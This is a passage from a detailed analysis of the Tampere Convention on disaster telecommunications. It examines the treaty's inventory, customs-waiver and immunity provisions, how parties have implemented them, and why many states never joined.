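Governments objected to the work involved. In its proposed amendments for the 1998 conference, the United Kingdom expressed concern about the resources that national governments and the international coordinators would need to maintain the "inventories and action plans" in the draft, and said it preferred "a simpler approach". Other delegations raised a legal difficulty. In some countries private companies or aid agencies owned the stocks, and no law let the government make them disclose what they had, so a state that accepted a duty to list those stocks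 might have been unable to fulfil it.

The drafters largely gave way. Article 8 kept the title "Telecommunication Assistance Information Inventory", but its compulsory part covers only authorities, not equipment. Under Article 8(4), a party "may, at its discretion" add information about specific resources and plans for using them. Aid agencies, companies and intergovernmental organisations may do the same. Any of them can also restrict who receives its material by writing to the coordinator, so a company could disclose its stock to OCHA but not to competitors.

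ITU's web page says instead that the Convention "requires States to make an inventory of the resources" and to develop a telecommunication action plan. The adopted treaty requires neither, and under Article 8 a party that lists no equipment and writes no plan has broken no rule. The page's description resembles the draft that worried the British and may have come from an earlier text. The page is unreliable on other points too. It says that the Convention came into force after 49 countries had ratified it, but the treaty needed only 30 ratifications.

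The coordinator could build on an existing register. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly had asked for a central register of specialists, relief supplies, equipment and services that the UN could call on at short notice, and OCHA set up its Central Register of Disaster Management Capacities in response. That register already contained information on national authorities, and telecommunication resources were an obvious addition.

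According to ITU's annotated text, OCHA's register was to include telecommunication resources in the sense of Article 8, but by 2007, two years after the Convention entered into force, the work had been "initiated repeatedly" and not completed. The text does not explain why, but the drafters' objections suggest a reason. A list of terminals becomes inaccurate whenever somebody lends one, breaks one or lets a satellite subscription lapse, and keeping it accurate requires staff in both the coordinator's office and the governments. Neither received money for such staff, and nobody was required to supply the information.

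Experts in the Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications and elsewhere proposed that the coordinator stop trying to collect inventories and keep only the names of the authorities that could request, offer, accept and end assistance. Since the Central Register already held national contacts, adding the bodies competent under the Convention might need little extra money. This seems to me the right choice, because in an emergency a current telephone number for someone who can check a warehouse is more useful than a three-year-old inventory of it.

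The annotated text suggests that the parties could amend the Convention to this effect. That would be a slow way to remove a small burden, because two-thirds of the parties must approve an amendment, which then becomes a separate protocol that needs thirty consents and binds only the states that accept it. An amendment also seems unnecessary. Under Article 8(1)(b), the provision the experts wanted to drop, each party only has to name an authority competent to identify resources, not list the resources themselves. The coordinator could therefore already keep a register of names and leave out the equipment.

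The inventory is a fair test of the wider design because it required only that governments send information and that an office keep it current, with no need for new technology or a disaster. Governments did not have to contribute to the ambitious version, the coordinator had no funding for it, and it stalled. As of 2007, the cheaper version was also still only a suggestion.

### Looking for a public list

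A relief organisation that wanted to use the Convention today would look for the responsible authority in the affected country, the waivers on offer and a model agreement to copy. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public list or collection of any of these under the Convention. ITU's web page on the treaty has the text in several languages, introductory slides, a guide to joining and a reference to the UN's list of members, but no national contacts, waivers or model agreements.

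The coordinator may still be complying with the treaty. Articles 8 and 9 require the lists to go to parties, other states, aid organisations and intergovernmental bodies, and do not mention the general public. OCHA could hold lists and send them to governments on request. But there is little sign of an active system. South Asian regulators apparently had no model payment agreement in 2012, and a small aid agency cannot use a list it does not know exists. Article 9(6) includes non-governmental bodies among the recipients because they bring in much of the equipment.

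The nearest substitute is a database that ITU's radio bureau maintains under Resolution 647 of ITU's world radio conferences, rather than under the Convention. The resolution provides for a database of emergency contacts and, where governments supply them, frequencies available for relief work. ITU's *Activities on Resolution 647 (Rev. WRC-19)* gives access to the entries, divided into terrestrial and space services. ITU's *Resolution 647 (Rev. WRC-19)* names the Emergency Relief Coordinator among the intended users. The coordinator, who is supposed to supply others with regulatory information under the Convention, would therefore get this information from ITU.

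In the 2015 version of the resolution, ITU's members instructed the radio bureau both to maintain the database and to help governments implement the Convention. The database's contents overlap only partly with the Convention's. It lists frequencies and regulators' telephone numbers, which help a team transmit legally, but not whether customs will release the radio, whether its operator needs a visa, or which ministry can accept another state's offer of help.

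Governments have also been slow to fill it. According to an undated circular from the period when the 2007 version of the resolution applied, ITU had received data from only 19 administrations for terrestrial services and five for space services. Canada and Malaysia appear in both groups, so the total was 22, or roughly one ITU member in nine. The radio bureau repeated its invitation to the rest, and the number may have grown a good deal since then. ITU deals regularly with every national regulator and was asking mainly for contact details and frequencies, but most governments still had not replied. It would be unfair to blame OCHA alone for the missing lists under the Convention, since ITU is better connected and had trouble collecting simpler information.

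### Other priorities in 2025 and 2026

OCHA's capacity for this kind of work has shrunk. In April 2025 Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, told his staff that a funding gap of nearly $60 million would force the office to cut about a fifth of its workforce of some 2,600. The cuts applied to the whole office, and their effect on its work under the Convention is unclear. But the Convention doesn't fund any posts, so nothing in it protects that work from cuts. If OCHA has to choose, it will probably keep staff in a current emergency rather than someone who telephones ministries about their customs contacts.

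ITU's development conference met in Baku, Azerbaijan, from 17 to 28 November 2025. Representatives of 160 member states attended, according to ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Provisional Final Report*. The Kigali resolution required the development bureau to report to this conference on the Convention. The delegates revised Resolution 34 again. ITU's *Mandate*, a web page on its emergency work, summarises the new version at some length, covering national plans, satellite equipment for stricken countries, early warnings, partnerships with companies, and artificial intelligence to improve warnings. The summary does not mention the Convention. This is weak evidence that the resolution itself omits it, but it does indicate which parts ITU now considers important enough to include on the page.

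National emergency telecommunication plans feature prominently there, and they could serve some of the Convention's purposes. A plan might well set out the import and licensing procedures that a party should report under Article 9. But a government writes its plan chiefly for its own officials, so a foreign team benefits only if someone passes on the relevant pages.

The Baku conference also adopted a statement on safeguarding public telecommunication networks during armed conflicts and disasters. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC advocacy enshrined at WTDC‑25* partly credits this to lobbying by the Cluster, the standing group of aid agencies that provides shared communications in emergencies. Four months later, the ITU Secretary-General reported on the follow-up in ITU's *Efforts to safeguard humanitarian telecommunications in conflicts and disasters* (2026). According to the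 report, aid agencies in several unnamed crises had "limited success in importing telecommunications equipment", the problem that governments negotiated the Convention to address.

The Secretary-General's report cites the Convention once, as a legal framework for reducing regulatory barriers. It describes no use of the treaty's procedures in these crises. It names as partners the World Food Programme (which leads the Cluster), the IFRC, interested governments and the Inter-Agency Standing Committee. It mentions neither OCHA nor the operational coordinator, although the Emergency Relief Coordinator chairs the Standing Committee. The agencies seem to be cooperating on import problems through humanitarian bodies that have members, meetings and staff, rather than through the office the Convention created for the purpose.

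ITU also has little money for this work. Twenty-eight years after ITU avoided a permanent technical role in the treaty, its Secretary-General identified a need for one dedicated coordination officer and invited member states to cover the post through voluntary funding, staff loans or secondments. The officer would work on the whole Baku statement, and the Convention is at most part of that.

In November 2026, 179 member states took part in the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, Qatar. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main priorities they agreed on, including emergency systems "for all hazards" and work to identify urgent connectivity needs for humanitarian assistance. The Convention is not on the list. Identifying needs is useful, but it does not settle who will persuade a government to admit the equipment that meets them.

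Delegates also had a draft resolution to consider on protecting civilian telecommunication infrastructure in armed conflict, posted in July among ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). Gibson's list mentions the resilience of cables, networks and satellites, but no separate resolution on war.

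## Customs, licences and legal immunity for relief teams

After a government accepts an offer, the equipment still has to clear customs and satisfy the country's radio regulators. Article 9 of the *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation* covers the rules that keep such equipment out, and Article 5 covers the legal position of the people and organisations who bring it in. *The Tampere Convention*, a module of ITU's training course, describes Article 9 as the core of the treaty.

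### Five kinds of barrier and six ways to lower them

Article 9 lists five kinds of regulatory barrier. Four are restrictions: on importing or exporting telecommunication equipment, on using it or the radio spectrum, on the movement of its operators, and on the transit of equipment and staff through a country. The fifth is delay in administering any of these rules, which can keep a terminal in a warehouse for weeks even in a country with a liberal import law.

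The article also suggests six ways to lower the barriers:

- **Revised rules.** The government changes its regulations permanently.
- **Exemption.** Named equipment escapes the rules while relief workers are using it.
- **Pre-clearance.** Officials approve equipment before they need it. An aid agency might register its terminals in a quiet year.
- **Recognition of foreign approval.** The regulator accepts another country's type approval or operating licence instead of testing the model again.
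- **Faster review.** Officials make all the usual checks but deal with relief equipment first.
- **Temporary waiver.** The government suspends the rules for a time.

Governments must do the work of revision, pre-clearance and recognition before a disaster, while ministries have electricity and time. They can grant a waiver afterwards, but only if someone with the authority to do so can be reached. The treaty describes both pre-clearance and faster review as "in compliance with those regulations", so a party could use either one and keep all its licence requirements.

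Article 9 applies to all parties at all times, whether or not anyone has asked for help. It also covers countries on the route. If Norland's aircraft has to refuel in Estmark on its way to Oruva, Norland can ask Estmark to ease the passage of the terminals, and Estmark must do so as far as its law permits.

### What the qualifiers leave binding

Article 9 requires parties to reduce or remove barriers "when possible, and in conformity with their national law". The second condition is awkward because the barrier is usually national law itself. It limits the duty to what national law allows, although international law does not normally let a state use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The most sensible reading is that ministries must use their existing discretion and revise the regulations they control, while acts of parliament stand until parliament changes them. A government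 that never proposes changing those acts has not clearly broken Article 9.

Article 9 of the Convention is binding, but its wording on barriers is weaker than that of the ITU's 1994 recommendation, a resolution recalled in the preamble. The resolution urged governments to reduce barriers and, "where possible", to remove them. Article 9 requires states to reduce or remove them only "when possible".

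Under paragraph 7, nothing in the article permits anyone to violate national or international law, including customs and export controls. A customs officer who releases a terminal unlawfully therefore cannot use Article 9 as a defence. Export controls also still apply, including those that states participating in the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 place on some communications equipment that armies could use. IFRC's *Law and legal issues in international disaster response* (2007) reports that such controls have kept some aid organisations from using the best equipment for their work, although exporting governments have made exceptions for certain disasters.

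| Duty | Qualifier | What a party must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce or remove barriers, Article 9(1) | "when possible, and in conformity with their national law" | Use the powers its officials already have |
| Ease transit for another party, Article 9(4) | "to the extent permitted by its national law" | The same, once another party asks |
| Report measures, procedures and conditions, Article 9(5) | None | Report them, though a party that has none has little to report |
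| Grant immunity, tax exemption and protection from seizure, Article 5(1) | "to the extent permitted by its national law" | Grant whatever its law allows |
| License equipment quickly or exempt it, Article 5(2) | "to the extent of its capabilities" and "in accordance with its domestic laws and regulations" | Do one or the other if its law and resources allow |
| Protect staff and equipment, Article 5(3) | None | All of it |
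| Return equipment promptly, Article 5(4) | None | All of it |
| Direct the equipment only to disaster work, Article 5(5) | None | All of it |

Apart from reporting, the unqualified duties concern staff and equipment already in the country, while the duties governing their entry all depend on national law.

### Who gets immunity, and from what

Article 5 imposes duties on the "requesting State Party", so they begin only when a government has asked for help under the Convention. A team that enters on an informal understanding with a ministry may be unable to rely on them. IFRC's study describes the article as obliging "signatories", which is too broad because the article does not bind a state that has only signed the Convention or a party that has made no request.

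The protection covers foreign people and organisations whose names the requesting state has received and accepted. It has three parts:

1. Helpers are immune from arrest, detention and legal proceedings, but only for acts "specifically and directly related" to the assistance. A technician who puts up an antenna without a building permit should be safe. One who starts a fight in a bar is not.
2. They pay no taxes or duties on their relief work or on the equipment they bring or buy for it, except charges that are normally part of a price, such as value-added tax.
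3. Nobody may seize the equipment, attach it to secure a debt or requisition it for official use.

The state need not extend these privileges and immunities to its own nationals, permanent residents or locally based organisations. If a Norland charity hires an Oruvan radio operator, she has no immunity under the treaty, even if she does the same job as her foreign colleagues. Foreign staff must obey local law and stay out of domestic affairs, which addresses the old fear that relief radios might be used for political ends.

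According to ITU's annotated text, the Tampere Convention was the first treaty to define privileges and immunities for people who do not represent states. UN officials already had protection under a 1946 convention, which Article 5 leaves intact, so the staff of charities and companies had the most to gain. But Article 5 requires a country to grant protection only "to the extent permitted by its national law". This limit affects those staff most, because a country's immunity law may cover only diplomats and international officials. If so, a charity's technician gets no protection under Article 5 until parliament amends that law.

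Some regulators read the qualifier this way. SATRC (2012), the South Asian regulators' council, advised its members that they had the right to grant helpers no immunity, provided they said so explicitly. The reading is harsh but fits the text, and an explicit statement at least tells a charity that its staff could face arrest, so it can decide not to send them.

### Are the barriers "waived"?

*A Life-Saving Treaty*, ITU's web page on the Convention, states that regulatory barriers to using telecommunications in disasters "are waived", including licences, import restrictions and limits on the movement of humanitarian teams. SATRC copied the sentence into its own report in 2012, and ITU's guide for prospective members repeated it in February 2025.

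The sentence is wrong, because joining the Convention does not in itself waive any rules. Article 9 lists a temporary waiver as one of six options, and a party has to enact or order it. The web page also contradicts the warning in ITU's own training course that officials need authority from national law. The error could do harm if a ministry concludes that it has nothing more to do after ratifying, or if an aid agency ships radios without checking the import rules.

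The field guide of the Logistics Cluster, through which aid agencies share transport and storage, says that a country that has ratified the Convention, declared an emergency and accepted UN assistance "cannot impede the use of telecommunications equipment" for humanitarian work. The treaty requires neither a declared emergency nor UN assistance. It relies on a request and the requesting state's consent, and Article 4(8) preserves that state's right to direct and control the assistance on its territory. The closest support for the guide's claim is the treaty's protection from seizure, which national law can limit.

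The guide's next paragraph is sounder. It warns that states that have ratified the convention "may find specific reasons to impede or deny access" and advises agencies to ask local authorities and customs brokers about restrictions before importing anything.

### One terminal at the airport

Suppose a technician from Norland brings one satellite terminal and a spare battery to Oruva after a cyclone. Oruva has accepted her and the terminal.

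Suppose first that Oruva has an implementing law. The law lists the types of equipment it covers, lets the communications minister put the emergency rules into effect, and requires customs to release listed equipment to anyone with a one-page form. The minister puts the rules into effect on the morning after the cyclone and notifies the airport. The customs officer checks the terminal's serial number against the form, charges no duty, and writes down the date by which the terminal must leave. The regulator has issued a general licence for that model, so the technician does not need her own. If a police commander later wants to take the terminal for his station, she can show him the section that forbids this.

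Now suppose Oruva has ratified the Convention but passed no such law. The customs officer has an import regulation that requires a permit for every transmitter. The technician shows him the treaty, which he has never seen, but Article 9 defers to national law, which requires the permit. The officer's superiors could discipline him for releasing the terminal but not for keeping it. The officer calls the regulator, whose office has no electricity. The next day a deputy minister signs a letter that satisfies customs, but the regulator then asks for a type-approval certificate. The technician might get the terminal within a day if someone senior intervenes, or might wait weeks. Oruva may not have broken Article 9, because its officials could not lawfully have acted faster.

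Other agreements may help the terminal clear customs. IFRC's *International Standards on Customs and Disaster Relief* describes the ATA carnet, a single document that replaces national customs papers and deposits for temporary imports. It also describes the Istanbul Convention of 1990, which has an annex on humanitarian goods. IFRC counted 37 parties that had accepted the annex in 2007. The annex covers equipment that foreign owners lend free of charge, so Norland's terminals could qualify but Estmark's rented ones could not. A customs officer is more likely to recognise a carnet than a telecommunications treaty. But these agreements deal with duties and customs papers, so the technician would still need permission to transmit.

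### Laws that parties have made

Finland began the approval process early. The government's *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle televiestinnän voimavarojen antamista suuronnettomuuksien lievittämiseen ja pelastustoimiin koskevan yleissopimuksen* (1998), a bill to approve parts of the Convention, said the treaty aimed to remove obstacles created by national rules such as type approval. Parliament passed the act in 1999, but a presidential decree brought it into effect only after the Convention had entered into force. Finlex's *Suomen säädöskokoelman sopimussarja* (2005), the official treaty series, published the act and the decree that February.

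Sweden dealt with immunity more directly. In *Regeringens proposition 2003/04:29* (2003), the government asked parliament to approve the Convention and amend a 1976 act on immunities and privileges. It proposed the amendment partly because of the Convention and partly because of changes at three satellite organisations. In *Internationella konventioner på telekommunikationsområdet om katastrofberedskap m.m*, the parliamentary committee recommended both steps and recorded that no member had tabled a motion in response.

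Sweden's method of amending its immunity act seems better suited to Article 5. An act that only gives the Convention's text domestic force includes the phrase "to the extent permitted by its national law", so officials must still find another law that grants permission. The Swedish amendment grants it directly. Neither method by itself gives customs officials a form or a procedure.

The Congreso de Colombia approved the Convention in *Ley 847 de 2003* (2003), the Constitutional Court upheld the law and the treaty, and the government promulgated the treaty in 2008. The communications ministry, MinTIC, has since cited Law 847 in the recitals of a decree text, next to a constitutional duty to respond to emergencies with humanitarian action. The ministry's lawyers evidently know of the treaty, but a recital does not require customs officers to do anything.

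European Union members make customs law jointly, so one government cannot necessarily waive an import duty on radios by itself. Ireland, Luxembourg, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, then a member, stated in reservations to the convention that full implementation would have to follow European procedures wherever the European Community was responsible.

Sri Lanka is the best-documented case of a party that did not visibly implement the Convention. It ratified in October 1999, and the Convention took effect there in January 2005, during the relief operation that followed the Indian Ocean tsunami. An IFRC case study found no evidence that the government or the relief organisations had taken the treaty into account. The government let some telecommunications equipment in temporarily without duty, but under rules it wrote after the disaster, which required special permission for satellite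 stations and restricted them. One UN agency could not get its radios cleared even though it already had an agreement with the government on its legal status. Sri Lanka may have had an implementing law, but nobody seems to have used one.

Seven years later, SATRC was still advising its members to "devise a clear framework" for licensing relief equipment and to decide what immunity they would grant. India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were all parties to the convention by then. The advice suggests that their neighbours had few examples to copy, but because it went to the whole region, it does not show that any one of the three lacked such rules.

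### Reports from the field in 2007

The IFRC's 2007 study drew on more than two dozen case studies and a survey of governments, Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and humanitarian organisations. Of the survey's respondents, 44 per cent reported problems importing telecommunications equipment for disaster work, and 40 per cent reported barriers to using it after it arrived. Among respondents at the headquarters of international humanitarian organisations, the figures were 70 and 83 per cent.

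These figures count the organisations that had ever had trouble. They do not measure how often shipments stalled or for how long. Headquarters staff hear about more operations than anyone else, which may explain much of the difference. Radios were not unusual, since 42 per cent of respondents reported problems importing vehicles and the same share had problems with medicines. The Convention therefore addressed only one part of a wider customs problem.

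Customs in Mozambique held IFRC radios for months in 2002, although IFRC had imported them to prepare for floods. Nepal did not exempt satellite phones from tax, licensing or import rules, so most relief organisations could not afford them. Aid agencies in Mali had great difficulty obtaining radio frequencies. Some countries required both the satellite company and the user to have a licence, sometimes for a very high fee. An earlier study of several countries, which IFRC quotes, found that such obstacles could prevent effective communications "until the disaster is over".

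Some governments press aid agencies to buy equipment locally instead of importing it. CARE's *Procurement, import and regulations*, its guidance for country offices, recommends local purchase wherever possible, to save time and avoid import problems. Hugh Peterken, IFRC's head of information systems, disagreed in the 2007 study. He said that even radios from the same manufacturer differ between regions, so technicians may not know the local version or have the tools to configure it. CARE's advice makes sense for an office with time to prepare, but Peterken's objection seems stronger for a team due to start work within a day.

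The study concluded that the Convention could address many of these problems, but it offers almost no evidence of whether the Convention did so, because only one of the nine countries it names for difficulties with radios, satellite equipment or computers, Sri Lanka, was then a party. Pakistan, where customs delayed satellite stations after the 2005 earthquake, did not join until 2009.

### The obstacles that ITU and the Cluster listed in 2022

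In July 2022, seventeen years after the treaty took effect, ITU and the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster described a disconnect between the people who ratify the treaty and customs officers, who are often unaware of it and "do not feel in a position to apply it". Their presentation, *Tampere Convention: Ratification and Implementation*, also listed the absence of national legislation, of coordination within governments, and of any settled process for putting the special rules into effect when a disaster happens.

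The presentation does not specify which parties have these problems, or how many do. It is still credible, because both organisations promote the Convention and had little reason to exaggerate its failures. Their list is also consistent with Article 9, which does not specify who declares that the relief rules apply or how airport staff find out. As a result, a country can pass a generous law and its customs officers can still be left waiting for an order to apply it.

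ITU and the Cluster proposed that a party first pass legislation, then inform the agencies that must apply it, and then decide how to activate it. The order is sensible, but the agencies must be informed repeatedly, because customs officers change posts and a country may go ten years between disasters large enough to need foreign radios.

They also pointed to a problem that no waiver by the receiving country would solve. Satellite terminals and radios often use lithium batteries, which can catch fire, so special rules apply to shipping them. The presentation says that shipping agencies interpret these rules differently, and it mentions delays by carriers, some caused by the Covid pandemic. Article 9 binds states, not airlines, and it leaves other international obligations in force. The technician from Norland might lose a day because an airline refuses her spare battery, before Oruva's customs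 officer sees the terminal.

Where there are no national procedures, relief agencies negotiate to get their equipment released. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's optional services include representing its members on equipment imports and helping host governments carry out their commitments under the Convention. This work should begin within 24 hours of the Cluster's activation. Negotiation can succeed, but it has to start again in each emergency and takes up time the Convention was meant to save.

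### The case for qualified duties

Governments might not have accepted anything stronger. ITU's annotated text records that, up to 2007, no state had made a reservation to the Convention's substantive articles, as one would expect if the qualifiers already let each state keep its own law. ITU's *Global cross-border circulation of radiocommunication equipment for use in emergency and disaster* (2019), a non-binding technical recommendation, encourages regulators to make plans and rules before a disaster, but its passage on removing obstacles still calls for national authorities to cooperate "when possible, and in conformity with their national laws". If governments wanted that phrase in a voluntary document twenty years later, they are unlikely to have given it up in a treaty.

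A qualified treaty can also prompt reform by giving a telecommunications ministry a reason to put a bill before parliament and a list of six measures to choose from. Ministers in Finland and Sweden brought such bills, and the Swedish one included a specific change to immunity law. But both are rich countries that are more likely to send radios abroad than to need them, and Article 5 matters most in countries that receive help. Colombia, which has more disasters, took almost five years to go from approval to promulgation.

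The need to win governments' acceptance explains why they would not promise to admit every radio or to exempt foreign technicians from the jurisdiction of their courts, but not why they could not promise to have a procedure. The convention could have required each government to choose at least one of the six measures, name the official who activates it and tell the customs service. Each government would still have been free to keep its encryption rules, its licence conditions and its right to refuse. As written, Article 9(5) requires parties to report the measures they have taken, so a party that has taken none can comply by reporting nothing.

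## Which states joined and why many did not

Articles 5 and 9 bind only parties, and most states never became parties. The August 2026 version of *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 50 parties, about a quarter of the UN's 193 members. Another 31 states signed but did not become parties. *Convention de Tampere sur la mise à disposition de ressources de télécommunication*, the French-language status record kept by the UN as depositary (the office that receives states' documents), also shows 50 parties. No other state appears to have joined as of December 2026. In mid-2026, a year after Saudi Arabia became the fiftieth party, ITU's web page on the treaty still gave the total as 49.

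### Thirty consents and a slow trickle

At the 1998 conference, some delegations wanted the Convention in force as early as possible. Others proposed waiting until at least half the members of the UN or ITU had consented, so that it would apply widely from the start. According to ITU's annotated text, Article 12's threshold of 30 states was a compromise. Half of today's UN membership is 97 states, more than have joined, so the Convention would still not be in force under the stricter proposal.

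The Convention took six and a half years to gain the 30 consents it needed to enter into force. Finland was the first state to consent, in April 1999, and Lithuania was the thirtieth, on 9 December 2004. The Convention entered into force 30 days later, on 8 January 2005.

Sixteen more states joined between the treaty's entry into force and the end of 2012, bringing the total to 46. Its entry into force might have attracted states that were waiting to see whether it would survive. Only four have joined since 2012: Burundi in January 2013, Albania in September 2014, Cabo Verde in March 2018 and Saudi Arabia in June 2025.

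### What a signature was worth

Sixty states signed subject to ratification, and 29 of them have ratified. The United Kingdom signed definitively, and the other 20 parties acceded.

The UN records 23 signatures on the closing day of the conference, while ITU's annotated text lists 33. Only nine of those 23 states ever ratified. Seven more states signed in the three months before the signature deadline of 21 June 2003, and all but Costa Rica are now parties. These small numbers suggest that signing at the end of the conference was partly a courtesy to the hosts, while governments that signed five years later had usually decided to join.

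No signatory has ratified the convention since Burundi did. The three states that have joined since then had never signed it, so the list of signatories is a poor predictor of which states might join next.

The list of signatories is a poor guide to which states have obligations now, and people who work with the treaty sometimes confuse it with the list of parties. The Logistics Cluster's field guide first assigns the Convention's duties to states "who are signatory", then in the next paragraph limits them to states that have "fully ratified". In 2012 SATRC, the South Asian regulators' council, listed Pakistan, India, Sri Lanka and Nepal as "signatories", although Pakistan had acceded without signing and Nepal had signed but not ratified. An aid agency that relied on that list could have wrongly expected treaty protection in Nepal.

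### The gaps on the map

Twenty-two of the 50 parties are European. Elsewhere, membership bears little relation to how often a country suffers earthquakes, cyclones or floods.

| Region | Parties | Signatories only | Neither signed nor joined (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka | Nepal | Bangladesh |
| East and South-East Asia | None | Mongolia | China, Japan, Indonesia, the Philippines |
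| Pacific islands | Tonga | Marshall Islands | Fiji |
| Caribbean islands | Barbados, Dominica, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Haiti, Saint Lucia | Jamaica |
| Central America | El Salvador, Nicaragua, Panama | Costa Rica, Honduras | Guatemala |
| North America | Canada | United States | Mexico |
| South America | Argentina, Colombia, Peru, Uruguay, Venezuela | Brazil, Chile | Ecuador |

The largest gap in membership is in the western Pacific, where typhoons and major earthquakes are frequent. No state from Myanmar to Japan and south to Indonesia is a party. Africa has seven parties, and another eleven African states have only signed. Russia, Germany, Italy and the United States, which would be more likely to send help than to ask for it, also signed without becoming parties.

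These absences matter more than the total suggests, because the Convention governs help between two states only if both are parties. The 193 UN members form 18,528 possible pairs, of which the 50 parties account for 1,225, or about one in fifteen. With 97 parties the share would have been one in four. Pairs are a crude measure, since most will never exchange equipment. Still, the delegations that wanted a higher threshold had reason to worry, because a treaty of this kind is of little use to its first members and its usefulness grows faster than its membership.

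### Reservations, and the dispute over European Community powers

A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or changes the effect of part of a treaty for itself. Article 14 lets a state make reservations when it signs definitively, ratifies or accedes, and withdraw them at any time with immediate effect. The article does not exempt any provision from reservations, although general treaty law forbids reservations that would defeat a treaty's purpose.

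Ten parties have made reservations or declarations, and the Dutch database records no objections to them. Colombia, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia rejected the procedures for binding dispute settlement. The statements by the other seven concern the European Community, through which EU members then made common law on customs and trade.

Only states can join the Convention, so an EU member that joined alone might make commitments on imports that it no longer had the authority to keep. The European Commission wanted the treaty amended to let the European Community join as well, and a working group of the member states examined the idea. In October 2000 the Irish parliament heard that Ireland would await the outcome before considering ratification. Ireland acceded in August 2007.

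The proposal came before the Convention entered into force, when Article 13, on amendment, did not yet apply. According to ITU's annotated text, any change would therefore have required the original conference to meet again. In comments from March 2006 reproduced in the same text, the UN's treaty lawyers wrote that an international organisation normally joins a treaty on its own behalf, not on behalf of each of its members. They called the question of whether the Community could consent to a treaty or vote in its members' place "delicate" and said it had already produced extensive correspondence.

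In a speech to the UN General Assembly in October 2001, the European Union's representative called on all UN members to sign and ratify the Convention. At the time, only two of the Union's own fifteen members, Finland and the Netherlands, were parties.

Denmark and the United Kingdom got around the problem in June 2003 by joining with a reservation on European procedures. Sweden, Ireland and Luxembourg later repeated it almost word for word, as did Montenegro, which was not an EU member. Spain made a stricter reservation in 2006, stating that it "cannot implement" provisions within the Community's responsibility unless the Community becomes a party. The Community never did, so on a literal reading those provisions have had no effect for Spain in the twenty years since it joined.

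The dispute probably delayed several European accessions. Ireland's is the clearest case because its government cited the dispute as the reason. The dispute does not explain why Indonesia and Brazil have not joined, or why eleven of the EU's 27 members are still outside. Any of those eleven could have used the Danish wording since 2003, and France and Belgium joined without making a reservation.

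### Why the others stayed out

The treaty record gives dates but no reasons, and few governments have explained why they did not join. Germany and Japan do not appear to have published any official reason. To ratify a treaty, a US president must usually send it to the Senate and win the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. It is unclear whether any president has sent this one. The rest of this section therefore relies largely on which states joined and when.

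Low awareness does not seem to be the main reason many states have not joined, although ITU has acted as if governments had not heard of the treaty. In 2006 its Plenipotentiary Conference invited members to work towards accession "as a matter of priority", and ten years later the head of its development bureau sent every member a brochure on how to join. Only Cabo Verde and Saudi Arabia have joined since then.

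This explanation fits Nepal even less well. In April 2012 the South Asian regulators met in Kathmandu and adopted their report on the Convention. The report noted that the treaty was not yet in effect for Nepal and recommended that members which had signed should complete any remaining steps "on priority basis". Nepal's regulators almost certainly knew this, yet more than fourteen years later the country has still only signed the Convention.

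Foreign ministries may know little about the Convention, because ITU's circulars and conferences mainly reach communications ministries. But a telecommunications regulator cannot join a treaty. According to ITU's guide for prospective members, only a country's president or monarch, its prime minister or its foreign minister can sign the document of accession, unless one of them has formally empowered somebody else. Regulators who know about the Convention must therefore persuade a foreign ministry to spend time on it, and foreign ministries have many other treaties waiting.

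The guide makes the paperwork look easy. It includes a short model document and an email address for the UN's treaty lawyers, and its list of parties leaves a space marked "NEXT…?". The guide seems to have begun as advice to Rwanda, since its table of contents ends with "Final remarks for Rwanda", but Rwanda has not joined.

The same guide warns that a parliament may have to approve accession, and any reservation, before the government deposits its document. This can take years. Among the 29 states that signed and later ratified, the median interval was just over two years, and 23 finished within five. Uruguay took almost nine years and Burundi more than fourteen, while India signed and ratified on the same day.

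Each of the 31 remaining signatories has had at least 23 years to ratify. A delay that long, across so many different political systems, looks more like a decision not to bother than the result of slow legislatures. In some of these countries, the bill may never have reached parliament. Slow legislatures would explain the states that never signed only if their governments had tried to accede and failed, and there is little sign of that.

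A government might not want to grant immunity from its police to foreign technicians with satellite terminals. In *Tampere Convention Ratification and Implementation*, a set of promotional ITU slides for governments, Zavazava said that the treaty "fully protects the interests" of states that request and receive assistance, and that the host government keeps the right to supervise that assistance. He may have been responding to concerns that governments had already raised.

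A government worried about control over communications has little to fear from the convention's text. It can refuse any offer, and Article 5 grants immunity only as far as national law allows. A state that was still uneasy could join with a reservation against Article 5, but none has. Even Saudi Arabia, which regulates communications strictly, made a reservation only on disputes. This evidence is limited because it comes from states that joined, and a government with serious worries about control would probably have stayed out.

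Officials may also object because they misunderstand the treaty. A security ministry that had read ITU's mistaken claim that barriers "are waived", but not Article 9 itself, would have good reason to oppose accession.

Many states have little to gain from joining. A new member could demand a prompt answer to its requests for help from 50 governments, but neighbours with transport aircraft and spare terminals would owe it no answer unless they had also joined. If the Philippines joined, for example, China, Japan and the United States would have no duty to reply. A state outside the convention can already ask its neighbours for help by telephone, and ITU will send equipment to non-members.

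The case for Norland joining as a possible helper is no stronger. Membership would protect its technicians abroad only in countries that are parties and have made a request under the Convention. If it often sends teams to Indonesia or Bangladesh, it would do better to negotiate an agreement with each country. The flexibility that Rahrig praised in the treaty makes joining less burdensome for both governments, but it also means that other members have promised them very little.

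This seems the best general explanation, because it fits both rich and poor states and accounts for the slowdown. Each large state that stays out makes membership less useful to its neighbours, which gives them a reason to stay out too. The explanation does not predict individual decisions well. Canada and the United States are both rich and have large relief capacities of their own, but only Canada joined. In Central America, El Salvador and Nicaragua are parties, while Honduras, which lies between them, is not. When a state has this little at stake, its decision may depend largely on whether one official took an interest.

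Some states will not accept a treaty until they can carry it out, so the lack of a necessary national law could also keep a careful government from joining. Some states that stayed out may therefore have taken the treaty's obligations more seriously than some that joined.

### Amending a treaty that is still recruiting

By 2007 there was a case for revising the Convention. Communications had changed a good deal since experts first met in 1991, and ITU's annotated text called it "desirable" to extend the Convention to information and communication technology in general. It also described the restriction to "disasters" as regrettable.

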